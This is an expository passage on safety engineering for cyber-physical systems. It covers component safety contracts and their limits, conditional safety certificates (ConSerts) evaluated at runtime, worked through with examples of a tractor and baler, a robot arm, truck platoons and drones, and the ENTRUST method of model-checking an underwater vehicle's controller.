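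Safety engineers also need to know how a component fails. An ordinary contract for the robot's sensor unit might cover only the range at which it detects people. A safety contract would also cover what the unit does when it loses power or its lens gets dirty, such as sending a stop signal within a tenth of a second. Graydon and Bate want suppliers to describe abnormal inputs and outputs, expected hardware faults, and how the component keeps its errors from spreading to other components.

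Graydon and Bate add two entries to each contract to show how far its guarantee can be trusted. One gives the confidence that the evidence justifies, often as an integrity level. The other gives the contract's status, such as a design target that may still change or a confirmed result. For example, a supplier may have measured that a program needs at most 1 millisecond, but the figure can change with another compiler or processor. Graydon and Bate would mark it "informative only", meaning that it helps a buyer choose the program but the buyer needs new measurements for certification. After recompiling the program, the buyer also has to rerun the tests that check whether its results are correct, because compilers have faults.

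### Strong and weak assumptions

A supplier who sells a component to many customers can guarantee more by adding assumptions to the contract, but fewer customers will then be able to meet them all. Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Strong and Weak Contract Formalism for Third-Party Component Reuse*, therefore separate two kinds of assumption. Strong assumptions must hold in every system that uses the component. Weak assumptions need not hold, but each comes with an extra guarantee that applies wherever the assumption is met.

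A strong assumption for the robot's drive unit might be that it receives distances in metres. One weak contract would cover dry floors at speeds up to 2 metres per second, and another would cover wet floors at speeds up to 1.8 metres per second. A customer with a dry hall can ignore the wet-floor contract. Neither contract applies on an icy loading dock, so the customer has no guarantee about stopping there.

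Sljivo and colleagues use the wheel brakes of an aircraft as an example. The strong assumption is that the two brake pedal signals agree. A weak contract guarantees that the brakes respond within 10 milliseconds on a named computer platform with a named compiler. The control unit has 5 of those milliseconds and the hydraulics have the other 5. Within the control unit, a computing channel takes up to 4 milliseconds, and a switch takes up to 1 more if it has to change to the backup channel.

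Safety contracts treat integrity levels in the same way. Each channel has a part that calculates the brake command and a monitor that checks it. If the monitor has no fault, the channel correctly reports whether its command is valid. If developers also built the monitor to Level A, the most critical grade, the channel does so "with high confidence".

Weak contracts can also describe how a system should fall back when conditions get worse. In *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP*, Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo wrote contracts for trucks that exchange their speeds by radio and follow each other closely to save fuel. With at most three late or missing messages a second, a truck keeps a gap of at least 5 metres. With three to six, the gap grows to 10 metres. With more than six, the truck relies on its own sensors and keeps 20 metres, or 30 if those sensors also become unreliable.

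### From a contract to a safety argument

A safety contract contains most of what a piece of a safety argument needs. In *Generation of Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Safety Contracts*, Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues turn each guarantee into a claim, each assumption into context for that claim, and each piece of evidence into a GSN solution. They also add a claim that each assumption is supported, often by another component's contract, which the diagram refers to through an away goal.

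Their example is the fuel gauge in trucks made by Scania. A safety requirement allows the estimated fuel level to differ from the true level by no more than 5%. The contract of the estimating software guarantees 1%, which satisfies the requirement. One way to meet this guarantee is to supply the software with a fuel consumption figure accurate to within 1%. The engine management system provides that figure, and its contract guarantees accuracy to within 0.4%, which is strict enough for the estimating software, as long as the data from the engine are less than 0.3 seconds old.

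Because the steps are regular, a software tool could produce much of the diagram. Where evidence is missing, the rules leave an undeveloped claim, so engineers can see what remains to be done. The method keeps requirements separate from contracts. The 5% requirement is specific to this truck, while the 1% guarantee describes what the software does and could be reused in another vehicle with a stricter requirement.

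Sljivo and colleagues also require evidence that the contracts are consistent with each other, correct for the requirement and complete. Completeness is the hardest of these to show. In the fuel gauge example, the evidence for it is a simulation under the assumed conditions, which can hardly reveal a condition that nobody thought of.

The contract modules in GSN and the safety case contracts that Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues describe in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* are about the written safety arguments for components such as brakes, whereas component contracts are about the components themselves.

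### When an assumption is false

Suppose the floor is wet on every run, although the drive unit's designers assumed a dry one. Then no run lies in *A*, so *M* ∩ *A* is empty. The empty set is a subset of any *G*, so the drive unit satisfies its contract even if it has no brakes.

In practice somebody should notice, because the joint contract still lists the dry floor as an assumption and the makers have to support it with evidence. An assumption that nobody wrote down is more dangerous. The stopping distances in the table are correct only if the person stands still. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop on a dry floor. The robot then has to detect them at 4.4 metres, but the sensor unit guarantees detection only up to 3 metres.

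Reuse makes such mistakes more likely. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Nancy Leveson recalls that navigation software that was perfectly safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to the loss of the Ariane 5 and its satellite when engineers reused it there. Graydon and Bate conclude that developers must not assume everything is fine just because all the stated assumptions hold. People cannot reliably list everything their software depends on, and nobody can prove that a formal model leaves out nothing important. Graydon and Bate criticise research whose reasoning works only if the list of assumptions is complete.

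In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues accept that contracts will be incomplete. They derive contracts from an analysis of failures, to focus effort on what could cause harm, and they use a safety kernel, a small part of the system that enforces its safety rules. For the robot, this could be a simple circuit that cuts the motor whenever something is too close. The engineers then need a thorough contract for the circuit but can tolerate gaps in the other contracts. The circuit still depends on the floor, though, because the floor affects how far the robot travels while braking.

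### Shared causes of failure

Benveniste and colleagues illustrate their 2007 theory with a control unit and a second unit that monitors it. Under the first contract, if the control unit is working, the system gives the right output. Under the second, if the control unit fails but the monitoring unit works, the system shuts down where the output would be dangerous. Combining the two gives a contract whose assumption is that the two units never fail together.

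How reasonable it is to assume that components fail independently depends on what could make them fail. Suppose a robot has two detectors and each misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person about once in a million people. But if glare from a window blinds both detectors for one person in 10,000, the robot misses people about a hundred times as often. Each detector may still miss only one person in 1,000 and so satisfy its own contract.

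The wet floor can do something similar. The water weakens the brakes, and its reflections might also reduce the detection range from 3 metres to 2.5, which an engineer who works only on the brakes would not find out. The robot needs 2.925 metres to stop from 1.8 metres per second, so that speed is no longer safe and the limit has to drop to about 1.6.

The usual reply is to make independence a separate claim with its own evidence, as the robot's makers did for detection and braking. The car standard ISO 26262 depends on such claims. It lets developers use a component with a lower integrity level than the system needs if they add a safety function of the same level and show that the two are independent. Graydon and Bate object that there is no evidence for the rule of thumb that two components of one level are equivalent to one component of the next level up.

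Engineers can make independence easier to show. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) proposes software architectures in which components can affect each other only through designated channels. An automated check of the source code can provide evidence that one program does not overwrite another's memory. This works less well outside the computer. On the Nimrod, the hot duct ran close to a fuel tank. If the duct's contract had covered only hot air and the tank's only fuel, neither would have mentioned the distance between them. Shankar and colleagues suggest a simple aircraft-wide rule that fuel and ignition sources must stay apart outside the combustion chamber. An inspector could check this without following a long argument.

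Adding a backup does not always help either. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had fitted a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. The piece broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

An accident can happen even when no component fails or breaks its contract. The truck contracts of Medawar and colleagues seem to allow this. Their strong assumption is that each truck's hardest braking lies between 5 and 8 metres per second squared. Two trucks could be travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, 5 metres apart, with perfect radio contact. If the front truck brakes at 8, it stops in about 31 metres. If the rear truck can manage only 5, which is still within the assumed range, it needs about 49 metres and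 hits the front truck. To prevent the crash, the front truck would have to brake more gently or the gap between the trucks would have to depend on the difference in their braking. The published contracts, which are only a selection, require neither. Medawar and colleagues say that such contracts are inherently incomplete, because they also depend on the weather, the road and trucks that are not yet on the market.

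Graydon and Bate give a similar example within one car. The speed control and the stability control may each work as specified, yet interfere with each other on a slippery road. An engineer who reads the two contracts separately could easily miss this.

Leveson goes further in her column and rejects the idea that one can assess a component's safety in isolation. Engineers can trace a system's hazards down to the behaviour of its components, but they cannot conclude that the system is safe from the safety of its components. She adds that in the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, the fault always lay in requirements that were incorrect, incomplete or unsafe. This is one engineer's reading, and after an accident, investigators can nearly always name a missing requirement. Still, it counts against relying on contracts alone, because a component can satisfy a contract that omits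 a necessary requirement.

Leveson instead proposes starting with the whole system. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* presents a method called STPA, in which engineers look for control actions that could be hazardous and then work out how each could happen. For the robot, they would ask when a brake command could come too late, or when braking hard could tip a shelf onto someone. One possible cause of late braking is that the controller's model represents the floor as dry when it is wet. In her column, Leveson calls an incorrect model of the controlled process the most common cause of accidents that result from unsafe control actions.

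A system's design can make this analysis easier. Dulac and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake. Contracts probably work best in systems like this, where the parts have few ways to affect each other, and they are harder to trust in a line of trucks driving 5 metres apart.

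Graydon and Bate agree with Leveson that hazards are properties of the whole system, but they would still let developers reuse a component's safety argument and evidence on three conditions. The guarantee must meet a requirement that comes from a hazard analysis of the new system, the stated assumptions must hold there, and the analysts must find nothing else about the new setting that undermines the evidence. The last condition takes the most work, because software cannot check it by comparing contracts. How much work contracts save depends largely on how often this condition fails. Graydon and Bate develop their proposal on a single fuel gauge and give no figures for how often that happens.

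## How conditional safety certificates are checked during operation

The makers of the warehouse robot can compare their suppliers' contracts before they build it, but a farmer who hitches a baler to another company's tractor has no engineer at hand to do this. The baler controls the tractor through a standard connection called Tractor Implement Management (TIM). It drives the tractor along the swath, a row of cut hay or straw, stops it when the bale reaches the right size and ejects the bale. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that also uses a scanner on the front of the tractor to measure the swath. The tractor, baler, scanner and cab display may come from four different companies.

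Nobody can certify every combination of devices, because a market with 50 tractors, 40 balers, 10 scanners and 10 displays has only 110 devices but 200,000 combinations. The TIM products on sale when Schneider and colleagues wrote therefore worked only for pairs of machines that their makers had analysed together. With Schneider and Trapp's conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, experts certify each device once, and software works out what a given combination can guarantee.

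### What a certificate contains

A conditional safety certificate (ConSert) lists the guarantees a system can give, ranked from best to worst, with the conditions for each. Some conditions are demands, which are safety requirements on another system, such as that a tractor never accelerates by itself. Others are runtime evidence, facts about the system or its surroundings that only become known during operation, such as the air temperature. Any check with a yes-or-no result can serve as runtime evidence.

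Schneider and colleagues write each guarantee as a graph

(*D*, *R*, *BG*, *E*, *g*)

where *D* is the set of demands and *R* the set of runtime evidence, all of them either true or false. *BG* is the set of gates, each an "and" or an "or". *E* is the set of arrows that connect the inputs to the gates, and *g* is the result, which is true when the guarantee is valid. A ConSert is a set of such graphs, one for each guarantee of each service.

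Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* opens an online book on ConSerts by the German research institute where Schneider works. Its sample code includes a guarantee that no people are in the outer area around a robot:

*g* = (*r*₁ ∨ *r*₂) ∧ *r*₃

Here *r*₁ means that the outer zone is empty, *r*₂ that a detected object is approaching at 2 metres per second or less, and *r*₃ that a health and safety engineer has approved the installation. *D* is empty because the guarantee does not depend on another system. The software evaluates the formula whether or not *r*₂ is an adequate condition. An assessor would have to ask why it is adequate, since an object that approaches slowly may still be a person.

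The generated code treats an unknown value as false. A sensor that stops reporting can therefore slow or stop the robot, but it can never make a guarantee valid, because the graph has no "not" gates that would turn a false input into a true one. A guarantee can still be wrongly treated as valid if a sensor reports that an occupied zone is empty.

### The baler's three guarantees

One of the baler's hazards is that the tractor starts moving when it should be standing still. Engineers grade the requirement to prevent this with the agricultural performance levels (AgPL) of ISO 25119, where d is stricter than c. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could still avoid it, and how often people are exposed. Here the harm is life-threatening and nobody could control the machine. Near homes, Schneider and colleagues assume that bystanders are exposed for 1 to 10% of the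 operating time, which gives AgPL d. Elsewhere they assume 0.1 to 1%, so AgPL c is enough.

The baling application has three levels of guarantee. The highest allows full automation everywhere, and the middle one allows it only in certain areas. The lowest is always valid, but it does not allow the baler to steer the tractor or start it from standstill.

In a simplified version, let *d*₁ be the demand that the tractor prevents unintended acceleration at AgPL d, *d*₂ the same demand at AgPL c, and *r*₁ the runtime evidence that the field is away from homes. Then

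*g*₁ = *d*₁
*g*₂ = *d*₂ ∧ *r*₁
*g*₃ = true

| Tractor's guarantee | Field | Best valid guarantee | What the baler may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgPL d | Near homes | *g*₁ | Full automation |
| AgPL c | Away from homes | *g*₂ | Full automation in this field |
| AgPL c | Near homes | *g*₃ | No automatic start or steering |
| None | Anywhere | *g*₃ | No automatic start or steering |

A conventional certificate would have to assume the worst case, so a tractor with AgPL c could not take part in full automation anywhere. With a ConSert, the farmer can use it in remote fields, but safety then depends on knowing where the field is. Schneider and colleagues suggest using a GPS position and an annotated map, and assume that engineers can make this mechanism safe. If the map predates a new housing estate, the system would treat *g*₂ as valid in a field beside the new houses.

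### From safety case to certificate

Schneider and colleagues assume the industry has agreed that the company whose application is in control, here the baler's maker, is responsible for the whole combination. Its engineers analyse the hazards of the baler and tractor together. They deal with causes inside the baler in the usual way. For causes in the tractor, they can either design the baler to detect and tolerate the fault or make the fault's absence a demand on the tractor. They only have to consider devices that the baler depends on directly. If the tractor relies on another company's sensor, the tractor's ConSert has to cover that dependence.

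Fraunhofer IESE explains how to turn the finished safety case into a ConSert:

- The top claim becomes a guarantee.
- Evidence of the form "if another system provides a service with these properties" becomes a demand.
- Other evidence that is available only during operation becomes runtime evidence, whether it comes from a sensor or from a person who inspects the installation.
- A strategy that needs all its sub-claims becomes an "and" gate, and a strategy that needs only one of them becomes an "or" gate.

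The test reports, fault trees and explanations stay with the maker. The machine carries only the logic that connects its guarantees to their conditions.

Engineers must also decide which facts to check during operation and which to cover with worst-case assumptions. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) discusses this choice for trucks that follow each other closely. Engineers could assume that the front truck never brakes harder than 9.81 metres per second squared and defend this figure with physics. They could instead measure a quantity, such as the truck's speed, and use the actual value. Measuring allows shorter gaps, but developers must build the monitor to the integrity level the hazard requires.

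Before the machine goes on sale, safety experts, an independent organisation or an authority check the argument by hand and issue the ConSert. They must confirm that each guarantee follows from its conditions, so every extra variant adds to their work.

### Connecting and evaluating the systems

When someone connects the systems, software first checks whether they could work together, a step Fraunhofer IESE calls composition. The software builds a graph, starting with the systems that have no demands. It then adds each remaining system if it finds guarantees that match all of that system's demands, and rejects the system otherwise.

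A guarantee matches a demand if both concern the same type of service and the guaranteed value satisfies the demanded one. For example, if a robot arm demands at least 0.5 seconds' warning before a person can reach it, a guarantee of 0.6 seconds is enough, because the range from 0 to 0.6 contains the range from 0 to 0.5. For an upper limit, the demand's range must contain the guarantee's, so a guarantee that a vehicle drives at no more than 1 metre per second meets a demand for no more than 2. This check is much like the refinement test for contracts, except that software performs it on machines already in use.

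The graph must not contain loops, which rules out circular reasoning. In Fraunhofer IESE's tools, users have to add the systems in a workable order themselves. Schneider and Trapp give each configuration its own conditional safety certificate (ConSert), so a baler without a swath scanner can still pass the check by switching to its standard configuration.

Composition shows only that the systems could cooperate safely. Whether they can do so now depends on runtime evidence, so the software keeps evaluating the ConSerts while the machines work. It starts at the leaves of the graph, with the systems that have no demands. Each leaf system checks its runtime evidence and sends its valid guarantees to the system above it, which uses them to decide which of its own demands are met. The process ends at the root, which is the baling application in the tractor example. If several guarantees are valid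 there, the software usually picks the highest-ranked one, and the application adjusts its settings, such as the maximum speed. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), treats this result as a safety certificate that the system issues during operation and can use to decide whether to run.

Runtime evidence can also concern the combination as a whole. If a guarantee requires two independent sources of speed data, the software can trace both sources down through the graph to check whether they share a component. This would detect two services that use the same sensor, but not a shared cause of error outside the model, such as glare.

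### A laser scanner and a robot arm

In an example from Fraunhofer IESE, a robot arm takes parts out of boxes on a workbench while a person brings and removes the boxes. The main hazard is that the arm hits the person. A laser scanner monitors the area around the bench, and the arm slows or stops when someone comes close.

The scanner sends a guarantee to the arm that nobody can reach the arm for a certain number of milliseconds. This time must be at least as long as the arm needs to stop. Engineers calculate the guaranteed time according to the standard ISO 13855, which assumes that people walk at 1,600 millimetres per second.

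The first step is the scanner's response time:

*t*₀ = (*t*ₛ + *t*ᵢ) · *n* + *t*ₚ

Here *t*ₛ is the time for one scan, *t*ᵢ an extra delay that protects against interference, *n* the number of scans the scanner evaluates before it reports a person, and *t*ₚ the signal processing time. With a scan time of 40 milliseconds, no extra delay, two scans and 35 milliseconds of processing, all within the book's example ranges, the response time is 40 · 2 + 35 = 115 milliseconds, during which a person walks 184 millimetres.

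The minimum size of the zone is

*S* = 1600 · *t*₀ + *TZ* + *Z*ᴿ + *C*

with *t*₀ in seconds and distances in millimetres. *TZ* allows for the scanner's measuring error and *Z*ᴿ for reflections. Both come from the scanner's handbook, and this example assumes 100 and 200 millimetres for illustration. *C* allows for a person reaching forward without the scanner noticing. It equals 1200 − 0.4 · *H*, where *H* is the scanner's mounting height. For an assumed height of 300 millimetres, *C* is 1,080 millimetres. The minimum zone is therefore

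184 + 100 + 200 + 1080 = 1564 millimetres

A zone of exactly this size leaves the arm no time to stop, because the scanner's delay and the allowances use up the whole distance. A zone of 2.5 metres adds 936 millimetres, which takes a person 585 milliseconds to cross. The engineers subtract the time messages take to travel between the devices, assumed to be 30 milliseconds, which leaves the arm 555 milliseconds to stop.

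The arm's stopping time depends on its speed, load, position and electronic reaction time. The table is based on the assumptions that the arm stops in 500 milliseconds from full speed and 250 from reduced speed, and that the scanner also monitors a smaller zone of 2.1 metres.

| Where the person is | Time guaranteed (ms) | What the arm may do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the 2.5-metre zone | 555 | Full speed |
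| Between 2.1 and 2.5 metres away | 305 | Reduced speed |
| Within 2.1 metres | None | Stop |

The scanner's settings matter as much as the size of the zone. If the scanner evaluates 16 scans before it reports a person, it will cause fewer false alarms, but its response time rises to 675 milliseconds and the minimum zone to 2.46 metres. A 2.5-metre zone would then leave only 25 milliseconds for the messages, which take longer than that.

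Two conditions in this example depend on a health and safety engineer, who must approve the installation, including any walls and fences, and confirm that the arm's speed modes are set correctly. If somebody moves a fence afterwards, both conditions remain true in the software until a person changes them.

### The monitor on a small processor

Each system needs a small program, called a monitor, to collect the evidence and evaluate the system's conditional safety certificate (ConSert). *Live in ConSerts* (Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos, 2021) presents a tool that generates monitors in the programming language Rust and applies it to a robot-assisted manufacturing case.

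The monitor takes a majority vote over its most recent readings, so that one faulty reading does not stop the robot. Fraunhofer IESE's *Evaluation Time* describes a test in which the monitor kept three readings. With three readings, a real change takes effect only after the second new one. At ten readings a second, the rate in one of the book's sample programs, this can take 200 milliseconds. If the stop signal passes through such a monitor, the arm has only 355 of its 555 milliseconds left and can no longer run at full speed. At 100 readings a second, the delay would be at most 20 milliseconds.

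The evaluation needs little computing power. Fraunhofer IESE ran the monitor on a 64-megahertz processor with 1 megabyte of flash memory and 256 kilobytes of working memory, similar to chips in safety-critical devices. The test joined all the evidence with an "or" gate and set every input to false, which is the slowest case because the program has to check every input instead of stopping at the first true one. One processor cycle takes about 16 nanoseconds, so even an evaluation of 10,000 cycles would take less than a fifth of a millisecond. In the robot example, people's walking speed and the scanner's delay matter far more than this evaluation time.

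The generated code is also short enough for a person to review. Fraunhofer IESE counts 150 lines for the basic program and about 10 more for each element of the ConSert, so a ConSert with 40 elements needs roughly 550 lines. When the institute published the book in 2022, it could not yet validate how a compiler turns this code into machine instructions.

### Trucks and drones

Reich and colleagues derived ConSerts for two trucks in an industrial case study. A person drives the front truck, and the rear truck follows automatically at a short distance. The rear truck is responsible for the pair's safety, because only it can increase the gap if the radio link fails.

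To calculate a safe gap, the rear truck subtracts the front truck's braking distance from its own stopping distance. If the front truck reports too high a speed, its calculated braking distance is too long and the gap is too short. The rear truck's best guarantee therefore requires that the reported speed be at most 2 kilometres per hour too high. It also requires that radio messages take less than 300 milliseconds and that the rear truck can measure its own speed reliably. The next guarantee allows an error of 4 kilometres per hour but requires a larger gap.

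The front truck can guarantee the smaller speed error, 2 kilometres per hour, as long as it can determine its speed from both its wheels and its engine. If the wheel measurement fails, it can guarantee only the larger error, 4 kilometres per hour. The rear truck then falls back to its second guarantee, without which the trucks would have to separate, and they can go on driving together. At 80 kilometres per hour, with the front truck braking at 9.81 metres per second squared, the smaller error changes its braking distance by about 1.2 metres and the larger by about 2.5, so the trucks would need around 1.2 metres of extra gap after the fault.

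More recently, Fraunhofer IESE and its partners used ConSerts on drones that search for people after disasters. *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system in the field and in simulation. Each drone has a ConSert that combines its hardware state with its navigation accuracy. The best navigation guarantee is an error below 0.5 metres. If the drone loses its GPS signal, it can navigate with the help of nearby drones or its camera, but less accurately. Depending on which guarantees are valid, it continues the mission, holds its position, returns to base or makes an emergency landing. Another ConSert, for the whole mission, determines whether the remaining drones can take over its tasks.

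Nikolaou and colleagues report that the drones were available 91% of the time and that the search software was 99.8% accurate. The system also detected fake GPS signals, and other drones guided the affected one to a safe landing. These results come from several techniques used together, so it is unclear how much the ConSerts contributed. Availability is also different from safety, since a drone that is almost always ready to fly may still crash.

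The drones were part of SESAME, a European research project with five industrial applications in areas such as healthcare, farming and manufacturing. The project's own report, in CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, describes significant improvements for robotics engineers who used its tools. These results are encouraging, but they are not evidence about accidents. Fraunhofer IESE also sells ConSerts as a consulting service. On its web page *ConSerts*, it recommends them for design work too, such as certifying a product with many variants step by step.

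### Digital Dependability Identities

A ConSert leaves out most of the safety case, which is a drawback when another company wants to know why a guarantee holds. Schneider, Trapp and their co-authors therefore proposed the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), a computer-readable file that contains a component's requirements, the argument that it meets them, and the evidence. The DDI also describes how faults spread through the component and how far others can trust the company that issued the DDI. Dependability includes safety and other properties, such as security. The maker issues the DDI with the product and updates it throughout the product's life.

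DDIs need a common format because suppliers use different methods and tools. A car company could then combine its suppliers' files into a DDI for the whole car, and software could show which parts of the argument a design change affects. According to Schneider and colleagues, car companies may have to assure more than a thousand variants of one engine and transmission control system in a year. Suppliers could hide confidential details. Schneider and colleagues also propose a central register for machines already in use, where developers can check whether a new product would work safely with them.

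Schneider and colleagues call ConSerts an "embryonic" version of a DDI because they cover only safety and are not yet mature. In 2022, Fraunhofer IESE still described the integration of the two as unfinished. The SESAME project has since developed executable DDIs, which add programs that monitor the system, diagnose faults and respond to them. On the drones, one of these programs estimates the probability that the battery, processor or rotors will fail. The ConSert then uses only the resulting reliability rating of "high", "medium" or "low".

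### Closed and open ecosystems

ConSerts work only if companies mean the same thing by each guarantee. If one company counts a slow forward roll as unintended acceleration and another does not, the software may match a demand with a guarantee that does not meet it. Schneider and Trapp therefore distinguish between closed and open ecosystems. In a closed ecosystem, all systems follow the same rules, and engineers know in general terms how the systems can interact. For example, makers of farm machinery share a communication standard and know what a tractor and a baler do together, even if they don't know which tractor will be used. In an open ecosystem, machines from different industries meet without such rules, and nobody can predict what they will do together. ConSerts mostly suit closed ecosystems.

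Agreement on shared formats and protocols has been slow, and *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) names their absence as a significant obstacle. Without reliable information about each other, systems must keep assuming the worst case. The problem is more institutional than technical, because competing companies have to agree on definitions before any of them benefits.

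The time available also constrains the check. A farmer can leave the tractor parked while the software runs the check, and can help by confirming that a part is properly attached. Cars negotiating the right of way at a crossroads cannot stop first to compare certificates. Their software has to finish within a fixed time while other cars arrive and leave, and no person can help.

### What true and false leave out

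A gate receives only true or false. If the limit for a speed error is 2 kilometres per hour, an error of 1.9 counts the same as no error, and 2.1 counts as a failure. Small doubts can also add up without showing in the result. If a guarantee needs ten pieces of evidence, each correct 99% of the time with independent errors, all ten are correct only about 90% of the time, but the "and" gate still outputs "true".

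Integrity levels reduce this problem, but they cannot express how certain it is that a camera has correctly identified a particular shape in fog. Schneider and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future versions could calculate with probabilities. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, a 2026 Fraunhofer paper, describes how to update a degree of confidence in the safety argument from data collected during operation. Trapp now directs a sister institute, Fraunhofer IKS. *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* lists monitoring assumptions and updating safety cases with runtime evidence among the institute's services.

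Schneider and colleagues point out, however, that the simple logic of ConSerts lets engineers build them to a high integrity level with ordinary methods, while it is an open question whether anyone can do the same for AI models that estimate risk.

### How much reasoning to leave to the machines

The software can only check conditions that somebody has written down. For example, a round bale can roll away if the baler ejects it on a slope. If the baler's maker did not think of this, no demand or runtime evidence covers the slope, and the software will allow full automation on a hillside as long as the written conditions are true. The robot arm has a similar weakness because its safety calculation assumes that people walk. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the 2.5-metre zone leaves the arm about 230 milliseconds instead of 555, which is too short for it to stop from full speed, but the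 guarantee stays valid.

One response would be to let machines do more of the safety engineering. Schneider and Trapp describe several stages. In the first, machines evaluate ready-made certificates. In the next, they would gather new evidence and adjust a whole safety case. They would then analyse hazards and risks themselves, which might allow them to detect the slope, and eventually carry out the entire safety process.

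Schneider and Trapp nevertheless recommend keeping as much of the reasoning as possible at design time, because a sound argument takes human creativity and experience. Certification bodies are also more likely to accept a method that resembles what they already do. *DEIS* (2021), a paper from the project that developed DDIs, describes moving the last stage into operation as "today hardly conceivable".

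In their 2024 paper, Schneider and colleagues want machines to assess the risk of the current situation, partly with AI models. A car might then keep driving with a minor fault on an empty road but stop in heavy traffic. They would back up these models with simpler, conventionally built safeguards and rely on those safeguards for safety. Schneider and Trapp also suggest combining ConSerts with ENTRUST, which produces new evidence when a single system adapts, so that the system's certificate could change along with its safety case.

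## How ENTRUST completes a safety case during operation

A conditional safety certificate lets a machine choose among guarantees that engineers worked out before it went on sale. With ENTRUST, the machine also produces new evidence. Whenever the controller searches for a new configuration, software calculates whether each candidate meets the requirements, then adds the result for the chosen configuration to the assurance case. Calinescu and colleagues devised ENTRUST for systems whose controller runs a MAPE loop, a cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing.

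The method has seven stages, five before deployment and two during operation.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model the controller, the controlled system and its environment | Engineers, with modelling tools |
| 2 | Check that the controller model behaves correctly | Engineers, with a model checker |
| 3 | Fill in the parts of the argument that are already known | Engineers, by hand |
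| 4 | Assemble the controller | Engineers, by hand |
| 5 | Install and start the system | Engineers, by hand |
| 6 | Choose a new configuration when something changes | Software |
| 7 | Complete the argument with the new evidence | Software |

The evidence may come from proof, simulation or testing, and Calinescu and colleagues do not prescribe particular tools. Their implementation uses two existing programs, UPPAAL for the controller and PRISM for the system it controls.

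### An underwater vehicle with three sensors

ENTRUST's main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean, for instance by measuring temperature or salinity. It cannot stay in contact with its operators during a mission, so it has to cope with faulty sensors by itself. It has three sensors that all measure the same thing, and its controller can switch each one on or off and change the vehicle's speed. A configuration lists these four settings, so (0, 1, 1, 2.8) means that sensor 1 is off, sensors 2 and 3 are on, and the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second.

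The vehicle has four requirements:

- R1: It takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- R2: Its sensors use at most 120 joules per 10 metres.
- R3: If several configurations meet R1 and R2, it uses the one with the lowest cost, *w*₁*E* + *w*₂/*v*. Here *E* is the energy the sensors use over 10 metres and *v* is the speed. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ express how much the operators care about saving the battery and finishing quickly.
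- R4: If the controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's rate, the vehicle stops.

Only R4 is a safety requirement. It limits how far the vehicle can travel without adequate measurements to 10 metres at the example's top speed of 5 metres per second. The other three requirements concern how well the vehicle does its job, so Calinescu and colleagues use the term "assurance case" instead of "safety case".

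### Model checking and Markov chains

A model checker is a program that examines every path through a model made of states and the possible steps between them, whereas a test follows one path through a system. The checker can therefore show that a certain fault is impossible in the model, but the real system may still have the fault if the model is wrong.

UPPAAL checks models that contain clocks, so it suits a controller with a 2-second deadline. PRISM checks models that contain probabilities. The simplest of these is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state.

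Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, give a small example. A software agent attempts a task and succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and runs out of time with probability 0.1. When it runs out of time, it tries again with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives up. Its overall chance of success, *p*, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of getting a second try and succeeding from there:

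*p* = 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.5 · *p*

This gives *p* = 0.8/0.95, or about 84%. PRISM does the same kind of calculation for models with far more states.

The vehicle's model also has to represent time, so it uses rates. A sensor with a rate of 4 per second takes four measurements a second on average, at random intervals. Each sensor's model has seven states, which cover switching on or off, taking a measurement, and whether the measurement is accurate. PRISM adds up the accurate measurements and the energy over the time the vehicle needs for 10 metres. For this simple vehicle, the expected number of accurate measurements is roughly

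*N* = (10/*v*) · (*x*₁*r*₁*p*₁ + *x*₂*r*₂*p*₂ + *x*₃*r*₃*p*₃)

where *x* is 1 for a sensor that is on and 0 for one that is off, *r* is the sensor's rate, and *p* is the share of its measurements that are accurate at speed *v*.

### What engineers do before deployment

In stage 1, engineers start from templates for the four parts of the controller. They fill in the names of the sensor signals, the rules for deciding when to adapt, and the steps for changing the configuration. They have to write the model of the vehicle from scratch, and it leaves the sensors' rates unspecified because those may change during the mission.

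In stage 2, UPPAAL checks the controller model against nine properties that every ENTRUST controller should have. Three of them are:

- P1: The controller never reaches a deadlock, a state in which it is stuck.
- P3: Whenever the system needs to adapt, the planner eventually produces a plan.
- P4: Whenever there is a plan, the executor eventually carries it out.

Engineers write these properties in a formal language. P3, for example, is

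A□ (Analyzer.Adapt → A◇ Planner.PlanCreated)

where A□ means "in every state the controller can reach" and A◇ means "sooner or later, whatever happens".

A guarantee that something will happen eventually is weak for a moving vehicle, so UPPAAL also checks R4. The check shows that the controller will plan for a speed of zero if the analysis has taken more than 2 seconds. Together with P4, this means the controller will send the command to stop. The model does not cover how the vehicle responds, because simple stand-ins replace its sensors and motors during the check.

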